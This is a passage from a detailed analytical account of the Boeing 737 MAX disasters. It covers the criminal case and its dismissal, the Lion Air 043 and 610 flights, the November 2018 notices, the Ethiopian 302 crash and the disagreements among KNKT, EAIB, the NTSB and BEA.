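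Boeing admitted that the statement of facts was true and that it was responsible for its employees' acts. According to the statement, after the Lion Air crash, Forkner's colleague, who had succeeded him as chief technical pilot, told an AEG employee that he had not previously known about the expansion. He also caused Boeing to give the AEG a misleading presentation, which said that the two sides had agreed to remove MCAS from the report but left out the November 2016 messages.

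The agreement cost Boeing about $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was to compensate airlines for losses during the grounding, minus what Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was for the victims' families. The penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total. This equaled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training and was the lowest fine in the range prosecutors had calculated, which went up to twice that amount.

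Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because they concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it. They also gave Boeing credit for the employees who had disclosed MCAS's expansion to FAA certification staff. The agreement nevertheless describes Level B training as a stated objective of the whole programme, which gives two technical pilots a motive but does not show that anyone above them ordered the deception.

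Forkner was not a party to the agreement. Prosecutors charged him separately, and in March 2022 a federal jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of wire fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion and that he was a scapegoat for failures elsewhere. They had also said that his messages described a simulator that was not working properly. The messages partly support this defence. Forkner described the low-speed activation as what a simulator engineer thought was happening, and his colleague complained that no one had told them.

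The verdict and Boeing's admission concern different questions, though they are hard to reconcile. Boeing agreed to facts to settle a case, and no court tested them. The jury decided only that prosecutors had not proved their charges against one man beyond reasonable doubt. The emails and messages exist, and the AEG's report did omit MCAS. Boeing admitted intent to deceive, but prosecutors failed to prove it against the only individual they tried. Congressional staff claim, based on their reading of Boeing's own minutes, that Boeing chose the Speed Trim label in 2013 to avoid scrutiny. Boeing disputes this.

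### The end of the criminal case

In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the original count, which the department's plea agreement describes as the most serious offence prosecutors could readily prove. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had overseen the case for years, rejected the deal and sent the two sides back to negotiate, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

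A year later, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and asked the court to dismiss the charge. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. In the new non-prosecution agreement, Boeing agreed to a further fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The two fines together equal the top of the range of fines that prosecutors had calculated in 2021.

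Judge O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025, although he said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He had written in 2023 that Boeing's crime might be considered the deadliest corporate crime in US history. But he held that the law did not let him refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed about the public interest. Boeing has no conviction in this case, even though it once agreed to plead guilty.

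Some of the families appealed. The department had negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting them, which O'Connor had found violated their rights under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. On 31 March 2026, three Fifth Circuit judges unanimously ruled against the families (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because the agreement had lost its force when Boeing breached it. They also found that the department had properly consulted the families about the 2025 deal in a video call, and that the Act gave the court no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

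Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. His complaint has some merit. Each ruling is defensible on its own, but together they mean that the court never decided whether a judge can set aside an agreement that prosecutors negotiated in violation of victims' rights. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

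The Fifth Circuit's opinion also states that pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS caused the crashes. That statement is background in a ruling on victims' rights, and the judges heard no evidence on it. It leaves out the faulty vane, the repeated commands and the hazard rating.

AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports that the estate of each person killed will receive an equal share of the $444.5 million, about $1.28 million each. Boeing has settled nearly all the civil lawsuits confidentially. Three reached a jury verdict, with awards of $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Boeing, obligată să plătească 29 de milioane de dolari familiei unei victime*. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* confirms the last figure.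 The May trial concerned the death of 24-year-old Samya Stumo. Boeing's lawyer told the court that her family should receive significant compensation and that the two sides disagreed only about the amount.

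## The two Lion Air flights: the same fault survived, then fatal

Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta on the evening of 28 October 2018 with a newly fitted left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, which the pilots knew nothing about, began pushing the nose down soon after takeoff, but they landed safely. The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a different crew and the same sensor.

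KNKT had flight data for both flights, but the voice recording it recovered covers only about the last two hours before the crash. KNKT seems to have relied on the flight 043 pilots' recollections for what they said and thought.

### Flight 043: twelve activations and a safe landing

Before departure, an engineer told the captain about the earlier faults in his speed and altitude displays and said the left sensor was new and tested. The captain mentioned the replacement in his briefing. A third pilot, a MAX-rated first officer from the Lion Air group, was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat.

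The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and ran for about 96 minutes, until landing. At about 400 feet the captain saw the IAS DISAGREE message. He held the nose at 15 degrees with takeoff thrust, gave control to the first officer, then checked the displays against the standby instruments and found that his own were wrong. KNKT thought he may have handed over control so early because he knew about the earlier faults and the new sensor. The first officer, whose instruments were correct, was now flying, and the captain was free to look for the cause.

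The crew raised the flaps at about 1,700 feet and engaged the autopilot, which kept MCAS from acting for about a minute. After the autopilot disconnected, MCAS began to trim. The captain was looking down for the checklist handbook when the third pilot told him the aircraft was diving. He told the first officer to raise the nose, and the first officer answered that the column was heavy. The captain told him to trim.

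The captain then noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down by itself a few seconds later. After this had happened three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that he had a runaway stabilizer and moved the cutout switches to CUTOUT. KNKT counted 12 MCAS activations in the about three minutes and 40 seconds before he did so, which means he probably missed most of them.

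A few minutes later the captain restored the power. The stabilizer ran nose-down almost at once, and he cut the power again. The crew trimmed with the wheel for the rest of the flight, which worked because the first officer had kept the aircraft reasonably close to trim before the captain first cut the power.

Accounts of the third pilot's part differ. The Los Angeles Times (2019), citing two people familiar with the investigation, reported that he had diagnosed the problem and told the crew how to disable the system. KNKT had not mentioned him in its preliminary report. Swaragita (2019) reported in *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* that KNKT's head confirmed, two days after the newspaper story, that another pilot had been in the cockpit. In KNKT's final report, the third pilot warned of the dive, but the captain identified the runaway.

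The final report is better evidence than two unnamed sources because KNKT had interviewed the third pilot, though its version appears to rely heavily on the captain's memory. In both accounts, a pilot with no duties noticed the descent while the captain was reaching for a checklist. The captain later had him watch the flight path, listen to the controllers, make sure nobody skipped a checklist item, and calculate landing speeds.

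### Why they flew on

About two minutes before he first used the cutout switches, the captain made an urgency call to the Denpasar controller. He reported an instrument failure and asked to keep flying straight ahead, and the controller agreed. He then completed his three checklists. None of them told him to land at the nearest suitable airport, so he continued to Jakarta, although the third pilot had asked about turning back. The aircraft was controllable and the forecast was good.

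Within a month of the crash, Fortune quoted the safety consultant John Cox asking why this crew continued the flight. KNKT found the captain's reasoning inadequate. The checklist handbook warns that no set of checklists can cover every situation and that the captain must judge the safest course. KNKT called the decision to continue "highly unusual" for a crew with both a continuous stick shaker and a runaway stabilizer.

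Boeing's records support this. In the 27 stick-shaker events they list for 737s, only four other crews continued to their destination. On one of those flights, the shaker started during the final approach. On another, it stopped once the crew finished the checklists. A third crew would have had to land overweight if it turned back, and the fourth was sure it had only an instrument problem. KNKT mentions no trim trouble on any of the four.

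The captain also seems to have known the flight was not normal. He recalled panic and mental pressure, and said the noise of the shaker made it hard to talk. He stayed at 28,000 feet, below the altitudes where aircraft fly closer together vertically and need a working autopilot. Over Java he made a second urgency call and asked for an uninterrupted descent into Jakarta.

### What the crew reported, and what maintenance did

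After landing, the captain told an engineer about the trouble and made an entry in the aircraft's log. He listed the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the elevator feel system. He left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer, the cutout switches and the hour and a half of trimming by hand. He told KNKT that he thought the faults he had listed had caused the stick shaker. Someone had moved the cutout switches back to NORMAL after landing, which removed a physical clue.

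The captain gave slightly more detail in a separate safety report to the airline, writing "STS also running to the wrong direction, suspected because of speed difference". STS is the Speed Trim System, an older function and the only automatic trim he knew. He had noticed the stabilizer moving nose-down by itself several times and had cut its power twice, but he still attributed the movement to STS. Even without knowing about MCAS, he could have reported that he had to cut power to the trim motor.

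Lion Air's safety department did not acknowledge the safety report until about 08:30 in Jakarta, two hours after flight 610 had crashed. The captain had sent the same text to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia and thought it described a routine technical problem. Under Indonesian rules the earlier flight was a serious incident, which Lion Air should have reported to KNKT for investigation. KNKT thought that staff had too little training in recognising hazards. Lion Air's refresher course, held every three years, included 30 minutes on risk management.

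The engineer in Jakarta, working from the log, flushed the left-hand pressure-sensing units for airspeed and altitude, cleaned an electrical connector on the elevator feel computer, tested both systems and released the aircraft at 02:30. He did not do a leak test that the flushing procedure required, but this probably made no difference because the pressure lines were not at fault. The procedures for airspeed and altitude disagreement called only for a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensors, so he could have followed both exactly and still missed a sensor that looked undamaged but read 21 degrees high.

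A fuller log entry might have changed this. An engineer who read that the stick shaker had run for a whole flight, on the side where a colleague had just replaced the sensor, would have had good reason to suspect that sensor. Cleaning a connector would also have been much harder to justify as the fix for a reported runaway stabilizer. The direct benefit to the next crew is less certain. Before departure, the voice recorder picked up the pilots of flight 610 discussing an unserviceable radio direction finder, but not the faults of the night before.

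### Flight 610: the flaps come up, go down and come up again

The captain of flight 610 was 31, with about 6,000 flying hours, and the first officer was 41, with about 5,200. Each had spent more than 4,000 of those hours on 737s. The captain said before departure that he had flu, and the first officer had received a call at four that morning to fly a trip that was not on his schedule.

The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway at 23:20:35 UTC, or 06:20 in Jakarta. The first officer read out IAS DISAGREE and asked whether the captain meant to return, but the captain did not answer. At 23:21:37 the captain told him to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not.

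The first officer asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, hoping for an independent figure. The controller told him 900 feet, but the radar display got that number from the aircraft's own equipment. The first officer then asked for somewhere to hold and reported a "flight control problem". MCAS had not yet activated. At this stage the captain, like his counterpart on flight 043, tried to hand over control, but the first officer said "standby".

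The flaps reached the up position at 23:22:33. MCAS ran for about 10 seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain pulled the column within two seconds but did not use the trim switch until MCAS had stopped. KNKT points out that pilots react to the force on the column, not to MCAS itself, so it is natural for them to pull first and trim later. The aircraft lost about 600 feet, descending at up to 3,570 feet a minute.

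Eight seconds into the drop, the captain called for the first flap setting. He probably connected the drop with the flap retraction, which had come immediately before it. MCAS stopped as the flaps moved out of the up position, and it stayed off for more than two and a half minutes while they were out. If the crew had left the flaps there, MCAS would have remained off, though the flight would still have been noisy and the instruments unreliable.

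The crew had no indication of this. With the flaps extended, the stabilizer still moved by itself, once for eight seconds and then several times for a second or two, presumably because of the Speed Trim System. When investigators tried both functions in Boeing's simulator, they found that MCAS with the flaps up behaved much like Speed Trim with the flaps down and moved the stabilizer at the same rate. Within a minute, the crew had seen both MCAS and the familiar Speed Trim turn the trim wheel.

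At 23:24:52 the flaps began to retract again. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of it, so nobody knows why. The flaps reached the up position at 23:25:27, and MCAS activated in the same second.

### Five minutes of trimming

From then until he handed over control, the captain answered every MCAS activation with nose-up trim. KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations in those five minutes and 21 seconds. They total about 96 seconds, which at MCAS's normal rate is roughly 26 degrees of nose-down trim, more than the stabilizer's entire range. The captain reversed nearly all of it with about 122 seconds of nose-up trim. The stabilizer stood at about 6.2 units after his first correction and 4.8 after his last, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

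On average, the captain let MCAS run for between four and five seconds before trimming, close to the response time that Boeing's safety assessment assumed. The trim switches also worked as Boeing expected. But he was now spending more than a third of his time holding a switch, and he never told the first officer.

The first officer was busy with the airspeed checklist. He had twice started on the wrong problem, then said there was no such checklist. He found it on page 10.1 at 23:25:17, three minutes and 40 seconds after the captain first asked for it, although it is the second item in the index on the handbook's cover. KNKT concluded that he did not know the checklist well.

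Finding the checklist did not help much. In one step, the pilots compare their airspeeds once the aircraft is "in trim and stabilized", but MCAS kept the aircraft from reaching that state. A display is then treated as unreliable if it differs by more than 20 knots from the value in a table. The two pilots' displays were only about 15 knots apart, so even in steady flight the comparison might not have shown the captain's to be unreliable. In the simulator, the investigators also found the checklist hard to complete with MCAS activating.

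Controllers interrupted the pilots throughout. After the crew reported a flight control problem, controllers gave them eight heading changes, one to avoid other traffic. The controllers' procedures did not list a flight control problem as an emergency, and the crew had not declared an emergency. The captain of flight 043 had made his urgency call within minutes of takeoff, and the controller had let him fly straight ahead.

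At 23:28:18 the captain sent for a Lion Air engineer who was aboard as a passenger and was not rated on the MAX. Half a minute later he asked someone in the cockpit to look at what had happened, but KNKT's transcript records no reply.

### The last minute

At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over for a while. The first officer trimmed nose-up for three seconds, which brought the stabilizer back to 5.4 units, and at 23:30:54 he said "I have control". The table shows what followed, with the column forces the recorder measured on the first officer's side.

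| MCAS starts (UTC) | MCAS runs for | Stabilizer then at | First officer's nose-up trim | Column force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 65 pounds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds | 82 pounds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds | 93 pounds |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ends | not given | none | not given |

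In these activations MCAS ran for about 24 seconds. The first officer trimmed against it for 10 seconds but needed more than 30 to cancel it. He was pulling hard on the control column the whole time, and the force peaked at 103 pounds. US rules allow a manufacturer to require at most 75 pounds of force from a pilot, with both hands and only for a short time.

The captain asked over the radio for a different route because of weather, gave the flight's number as 650, and said he could not determine his altitude because the instruments all disagreed. At 23:31:33 and again three seconds later, the first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down. The captain answered, "it's ok". At that point the nose was only two degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at about 1,900 feet a minute. Ten seconds later it was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute, and the recording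 ended at 23:31:54.

KNKT's timeline contains 27 MCAS activations, including one at 23:22:33, before the flaps were extended again. After the final flap retraction, there were 21 while the captain was flying and five after he asked the first officer to take over, which matches KNKT's own count of "at least 26" for that period. In discussing the captain's reactions, KNKT also seems to treat the eight-second run at 23:22:54 as MCAS, but the flaps were extended then, so MCAS should not have been able to act.

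KNKT could not establish why the captain did not mention the trimming. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, he may have been too busy, or he may have assumed that any pilot would feel the need to trim. Lion Air's manual did not require a pilot handing over control to describe how the aircraft was handling.

### Why one crew recovered

The crew of flight 610 had time to recognise the fault, since their captain held MCAS off for longer than flight 043's crew had taken to reach the cutout switches. But he had to diagnose the fault while flying, and the other pilot, who might have noticed the pattern, was reading about airspeed. On flight 043, the pilot who was not flying identified the runaway.

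Flight 043's captain also knew that the aircraft had a new angle-of-attack sensor, had obtained a quiet route from the controller, and had a third pilot behind him. Any of these may have mattered, but two flights are too few to separate their effects. Luck also played a part. If the first officer of flight 610 had accepted control when the captain first offered it, 19 seconds before MCAS activated, the situations in the two cockpits would have been much more alike.

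### KNKT's contributing factors

According to Cranfield University, KNKT listed nine factors that contributed to the accident. Euronews (2019) summarised the findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The table sorts the failings that KNKT discusses in its analysis by whether they concern MCAS. Its entries are not KNKT's formal list of nine factors, and some of them overlap.

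| Failing | Does it concern MCAS? | Effect on flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and trim out every activation | Yes | Boeing rated a false activation too mildly |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Yes | One bad reading was enough to trigger it |
| Manuals and training left MCAS out | Yes | The crew had no explanation for the trim |
| The AOA DISAGREE alert did not work | Indirectly | Neither pilots nor engineers had a message pointing to the sensors |
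| The repair shop miscalibrated the sensor, and nobody could show that it passed its installation test | No | The false reading itself |
| Flight 043's crew left the stick shaker and the runaway out of the log | No | The engineer worked on the wrong parts |
| Lion Air and its maintenance contractor handled repeated faults poorly | No | The aircraft kept flying with an unresolved problem |
| The first officer did not know the checklist and had a record of handling difficulties | No | Slow diagnosis, and too little trim in the last minute |
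| The pilots did not share tasks or brief the handover | No | The first officer did not know that he had to keep trimming |
| Alarms and radio calls overloaded the crew | Partly | They never identified the runaway |

The maintenance failings had begun before the sensor change. Lion Air counted a fault as repetitive if it came back twice in 30 days, but its contractor did so only if it came back three times. None of the log pages that KNKT received contained the fault codes that direct an engineer to the right procedure. On 28 October, a different crew took off for Denpasar even though the captain's speed and altitude displays had most likely failed soon after engine start. The company's manual did not permit takeoff with those displays failed.

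These failings explain how the plane came to take off with a false sensor reading, and partly why this crew did not overcome it, but not why a false reading could bring down an airliner. Many of the older 737s whose crews coped with a false stick shaker presumably also had a maintenance error in their history, and it is unlikely that every crew coordinated well, but none of them had to deal with MCAS. KNKT, which does not apportion blame, wrote of the MAX that "The aircraft design should not have allowed this situation."

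KNKT's numerical case against relying on a single sensor is weaker than its conclusion. It estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, so one failure gave a rate of one per million sensor-hours. That is ten times the limit for a hazardous failure, but a single event is weak evidence for a rate. KNKT also cites 25 stick-shaker events on 737s in more than 240 million flight hours, a rate of about one in ten million, which is at the limit. The true rate is probably higher, since the count includes only reported events around takeoff. The single-failure rule is a better objection because it applies whatever the failure rate.

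Over five years, the first officer's examiners noted difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand, a wrong idea of how to recover from a stall, and one failure to identify the right checklist. Each time, Lion Air responded with more briefing or practice, which KNKT judged ineffective. The captain had passed every check, with remarks about communication and teamwork. KNKT concluded that the captain had learned from training or experience to hold the trim switch for as long as necessary, and that the first officer had not.

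The flight data support that conclusion. It is harder to say how unusual the first officer was, because KNKT's training summaries cover only the accident crew, and critical remarks may be common in pilots' files. He had also spent the previous five minutes reading, and nobody had told him that the aircraft he was taking over needed constant trimming. He was a qualified airline pilot with more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and Boeing's safety assessment had to hold for him as well as for the captain.

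## Ethiopian 302 and the four months before it: disclosure without redesign

Boeing first responded to the Lion Air crash by telling pilots about the fault. On 6 November 2018, eight days after flight 610, it issued a bulletin for the MAX's operations manual, and the next day the FAA made the instructions compulsory with an emergency airworthiness directive. Boeing was now concealing less, but MCAS still relied on one vane and could still repeat its commands without limit. Airlines flew the aircraft in that state until a second one crashed in March 2019.

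### The notices of November 2018

The two notices warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and told crews to respond with the runaway stabilizer checklist. The directive followed an analysis by Boeing and, according to EAIB, listed dangers including difficulty controlling the aircraft, a significant loss of altitude and "possible impact with terrain".

Neither notice named MCAS. The directive referred only to a false reading reaching the "flight control system". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure covers the omission under the heading "Omitting MCAS". A few days later, Boeing sent airlines a message that named and described MCAS.

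In the cockpit, the order of actions mattered more than the system's name. EAIB's analysis, which AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces at length, describes a note in Boeing's bulletin saying that pilots could use the electric trim to rebalance the aircraft before moving the cutout switches. The checklist alongside it went straight to the switches. EAIB objected that the note matched neither the checklist nor the way pilots had practised the checklist.

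### Why the MAX kept flying

In December 2018 the FAA used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology to estimate the danger of leaving MCAS as it was. The FAA reportedly predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two years if the fleet flew for 30 years.

The House committee titled its discussion of this analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". In the FAA's defence, the estimate assumed that nobody would fix the software, and Boeing was already working on a fix. The FAA was accepting the risk for some months, in a fleet that was still small, and relying on the notices to limit that risk.

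A rough calculation suggests how much depended on the notices. By KNKT's estimate, the fleet had flown about 500,000 hours, in which one sensor fault had set off MCAS. If the fleet averaged 300 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, it flew about 317,000 hours in the 132 days between the crashes. At the earlier rate, one would expect 0.63 further faults in that time, or a 47 per cent chance of at least one. A rate based on a single event could be several times too high or too low, but it gave no reason to expect no further faults before the software was ready.

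The chance of a crash over those 132 days then depended on how many crews would recover from the fault. It was about 0.6 per cent if 99 in 100 did, and about 27 per cent if only half did. Two crews had faced the fault so far, and one had crashed. Neither had seen the notices, so it was reasonable to expect crews who had seen them to do better, but nobody had evidence of how much better.

The wait for revised MCAS software lasted longer than the four months between the crashes. In April 2019, after the Ethiopian investigators published their preliminary report, AVweb's *Investigators Fault MCAS In Ethiopian Crash* reported that the software was still weeks or months from approval.

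### What reached Ethiopian's pilots

Regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through Logipad, the software it used to send documents to its pilots' electronic flight bags. The French investigators objected that the airline sent such information only through Logipad, which gave it no way to check that crews had read and understood the material (BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*).

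EAIB concluded that the pilots of flight 302 knew about the instructions, but neither seems to have had much chance to practise them. The captain's last simulator check was on 1 October 2018, four weeks before the Lion Air crash. The first officer had one on 3 December, but EAIB lists it under the older 737 models.

The bulletin may have misled the pilots by describing an angle-of-attack failure "that occurs during manual flight only". A vane can fail at any time, but MCAS operates only when the autopilot is off. EAIB suggested that a pilot might read the phrase to mean that engaging the autopilot would solve the whole problem. The airline had also sent Boeing questions after the Lion Air crash, and EAIB thought that an answer to one of them could have given pilots better guidance on the trim procedure. It lists Boeing's failure to address the questions as a contributing factor.

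Boeing delivered the accident aircraft, ET-AVJ, on 15 November, nine days after issuing the bulletin. The maintenance records show that the airline complied with the FAA's directive through a flight manual revision dated 8 November, but nobody had changed the aircraft itself.

### Takeoff to the first activation

The captain of flight 302 was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25, had 361 hours in all, and had been qualified for line flying since 1 February.

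The left vane failed at 05:38:44 UTC, or 08:38 in Addis Ababa, just after liftoff. Investigators disagree about why, but agree that its readings were false from then on. The captain's column began to shake, and he lowered the nose from 15 degrees to between 7 and 8. Twelve seconds after the failure he tried to engage the autopilot, but it did not engage. He tried again a few seconds later, and when that failed too, he asked in Amharic, "What's going on?" but the first officer did not answer.

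The third attempt to engage the autopilot succeeded at about 1,000 feet above the ground. The autopilot then lowered the nose to reach the false minimum speed, and trimmed the stabilizer from 5.6 units to 4.6. At 05:39:45 the captain called for the flaps to come up. Eleven seconds later the autopilot disconnected, while the flaps were still moving and the aircraft was sinking at about 1,400 feet a minute.

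The engines were at takeoff thrust, about 94 per cent of maximum fan speed. The automatic throttle should have reduced thrust for the climb at about the moment MCAS first activated, but the false data had stopped the throttle from doing so. Neither pilot seems to have noticed that thrust was still at the takeoff setting.

### Two activations in half a minute

The table lists the four MCAS commands that EAIB identified in the flight data. The position of 0.4 units was calculated from MCAS's normal rate, and the other positions come from the recorder.

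| MCAS starts (UTC) | Duration of command | Stabilizer movement | Crew's electric trim | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 units | about 2 seconds nose-up | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | about 7 seconds | 2.3 to about 0.4 units | 9 seconds nose-up | 2.3 units |
| 05:40:43 | not given | none, power off | not available | 2.3 units |
| 05:43:21 | about 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 units | none recorded | 1.0 units |

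During the first activation, the captain pulled with more than 90 pounds of force and told the first officer that they had a flight control problem. A ground proximity warning sounded: "Don't sink." The captain then pressed the trim switch for about two seconds, but reversing the activation would have taken more than 12. EAIB suggests that the short press was muscle memory, because pilots usually trim for two or three seconds at a time.

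Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS started again. The captain repeatedly called for trim, and this time he trimmed for nine seconds, which reversed the second activation but left most of the first in place. Meanwhile the first officer asked, "Stab trim cut-out?" The captain agreed, and the first officer moved the switches.

EAIB could not say why the captain's trimming ended at 2.3 units. The flight recorder logs a pilot's trim command only while both cutout switches are in the normal position, so the data would look the same whether he released the thumb switch or the first officer cut power to the electric trim. The first officer announced the cutout at 05:40:37, the same second the recorded trimming ended. EAIB puts the switch movement about a second later, while BEA puts it during the nine seconds of trimming. If BEA is right, the first officer, following the checklist, disabled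 the electric trim while the captain was still using it.

The Ethiopian crew cut the power 38 seconds after the stabilizer first moved. The crew of Lion Air 043, who knew nothing about MCAS, had taken about three minutes and 40 seconds. Pilots who knew about the fault would be expected to reach the switches sooner, and these did, though two flights cannot prove that the notices made the difference. By then, however, their aircraft was badly out of trim, whereas the Lion Air crew had kept theirs reasonably close.

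### Two and a half minutes on the column

When the power went off, the aircraft was 1,500 feet above the airport and flying at 332 knots. The captain was holding the nose up with about 80 pounds of force. MCAS issued another command five seconds later, but without power the motor did not move.

The captain now asked the first officer to pull with him. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The pitch varied between 7 degrees up and 2 degrees down, and the vertical speed between a climb of 4,400 feet a minute and a descent of 2,500. The force on the column averaged 94 pounds over the two and a half minutes the electric trim was off, well above the 75-pound limit US rules set for force applied briefly.

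At 05:41:21 the overspeed warning sounded and continued until the end of the flight. Both pilots said "speed", but neither pulled back the thrust levers. The first officer's display showed the correct airspeed, which settled between 360 and 375 knots. The captain's display showed between 335 and 350.

At 05:41:46 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try by hand. The voice recorder picked up a click like a trim wheel handle folding out, then sounds of strain. After about four seconds the first officer reported that the wheel was not working either.

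Investigators later reproduced this in a flight simulator and on a test rig with real flight controls. With the stabilizer as far out of trim as on flight 302, and the captain pulling on the column, they found even one complete turn of the trim wheel extremely difficult. Bringing the aircraft back into trim would have taken about 40 turns. Boeing's training manual says that turning the wheel may need both pilots in such conditions, but both pilots on flight 302 were already needed on the column.

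### Power restored

The captain had asked to return to the airport, and the aircraft had begun to turn. At 05:43:04 he asked whether they should pull together and said the pitch was not enough. Four seconds later he said "Put them up", and the recorder picked up a click that sounded like the cutout switches going back to normal.

The crew tried the autopilot again, but it did not engage. They also made two short nose-up trim inputs, which confirm that the power was back. Their reason for restoring it is not in the transcript, but both the autopilot and the trim inputs needed the motor. The captain may still have thought that the autopilot would stop the problem, as the bulletin could be read to suggest.

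MCAS activated for the last time at 05:43:21. It ran for about five seconds, probably less than before because the Mach number was higher, and moved the stabilizer to 1.0 units. Near the end of the activation, the pilots' pull weakened from 100 pounds to 78 in three and a half seconds, and the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to nearly 8 below. They then pulled harder than before, but the nose kept dropping. EAIB's detailed account gives a peak force of 180 pounds, while its summary gives 110.

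The recordings stopped 23 seconds after the last activation began. The aircraft was then more than 40 degrees nose-down and flying at about 500 knots. It hit a field 28 nautical miles from the airport and left a crater about 10 metres deep.

### The grounding

Ethiopia, China and the European Union grounded the MAX within days. The FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities with Lion Air 610. About 370 aircraft stopped flying, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

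The second crash made it harder to treat Lion Air 610 as the product of a badly repaired sensor, poor maintenance and a crew who lacked information. The Ethiopian aircraft was under four months old, its left vane had worked normally until after liftoff, and its pilots had received the notices. Whatever broke the vane, the main safeguard the FAA and Boeing had added in November failed on what seems to have been its first real test.

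### Three investigators, two accounts

The airline's chief executive, Tewolde GebreMariam, said in April that the preliminary report showed the pilots had followed the recommended procedures (Australian Aviation). AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)* pointed out that restoring the trim power went against Boeing's guidance and let MCAS move the stabilizer again. The investigators later disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered.

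EAIB's final report, dated 23 December 2022, lists the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading. It calls the system's activation "unrecoverable". All ten contributing factors concern MCAS or Boeing, including the reliance on a single sensor, the assumptions about pilots, the missing AOA DISAGREE alert and the lack of training.

The NTSB and BEA both accept that MCAS contributed to the accident. But the NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered, even with MCAS pushing the nose down, if they had managed the event according to the existing procedures. BEA proposed five more contributing factors. Four concern the crew: they missed two procedures before MCAS activated, persisted with the autopilot, used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust. The fifth is the airline's use of Logipad.

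Countries that take part in an investigation can ask for their comments to be appended to the final report. According to the NTSB (2022), EAIB instead linked to an out-of-date version of the American comments. The NTSB then published the current version itself. BEA made the same complaint and also published its own comments. AviationPros called such a split among investigating authorities rare.

Much of BEA's case concerns the 76 seconds between the vane's failure and the first MCAS activation. By its account, the IAS DISAGREE message appeared on both displays five seconds after the stick shaker started, and ALT DISAGREE two seconds later. The IAS DISAGREE message should have led the crew to the unreliable airspeed checklist. Following it, they would have disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, raised the nose to 10 degrees and reduced thrust to 80 per cent.

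The recorder does not log these messages, and according to Aviation Week, EAIB maintained that they never appeared. The Americans and French have a stronger case that they did. The speeds and altitudes differed by more than was needed to trigger the messages, simulator tests produced them, and pilots on both Lion Air flights saw IAS DISAGREE in similar conditions. The Ethiopian crew never mentioned the messages, and BEA thinks the crew probably didn't notice them. This supports BEA on the procedure, but it also fits EAIB's description of a crew with too many alarms to absorb.

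BEA also faulted the pilots for not completing the stall recovery procedure, which begins with disconnecting the autopilot and automatic throttle and lowering the nose. EAIB replied that Ethiopian's pilots had trained for stalls as Boeing's manual recommended, with the automatic throttle already disconnected, and that the manual had no exercise for a stall warning just after takeoff. Stall recovery is also hard to combine with the unreliable airspeed procedure, which requires holding the nose at a fixed 10 degrees. A crew 50 feet above the ground with a false stall warning cannot keep lowering the nose until the control column stops shaking.

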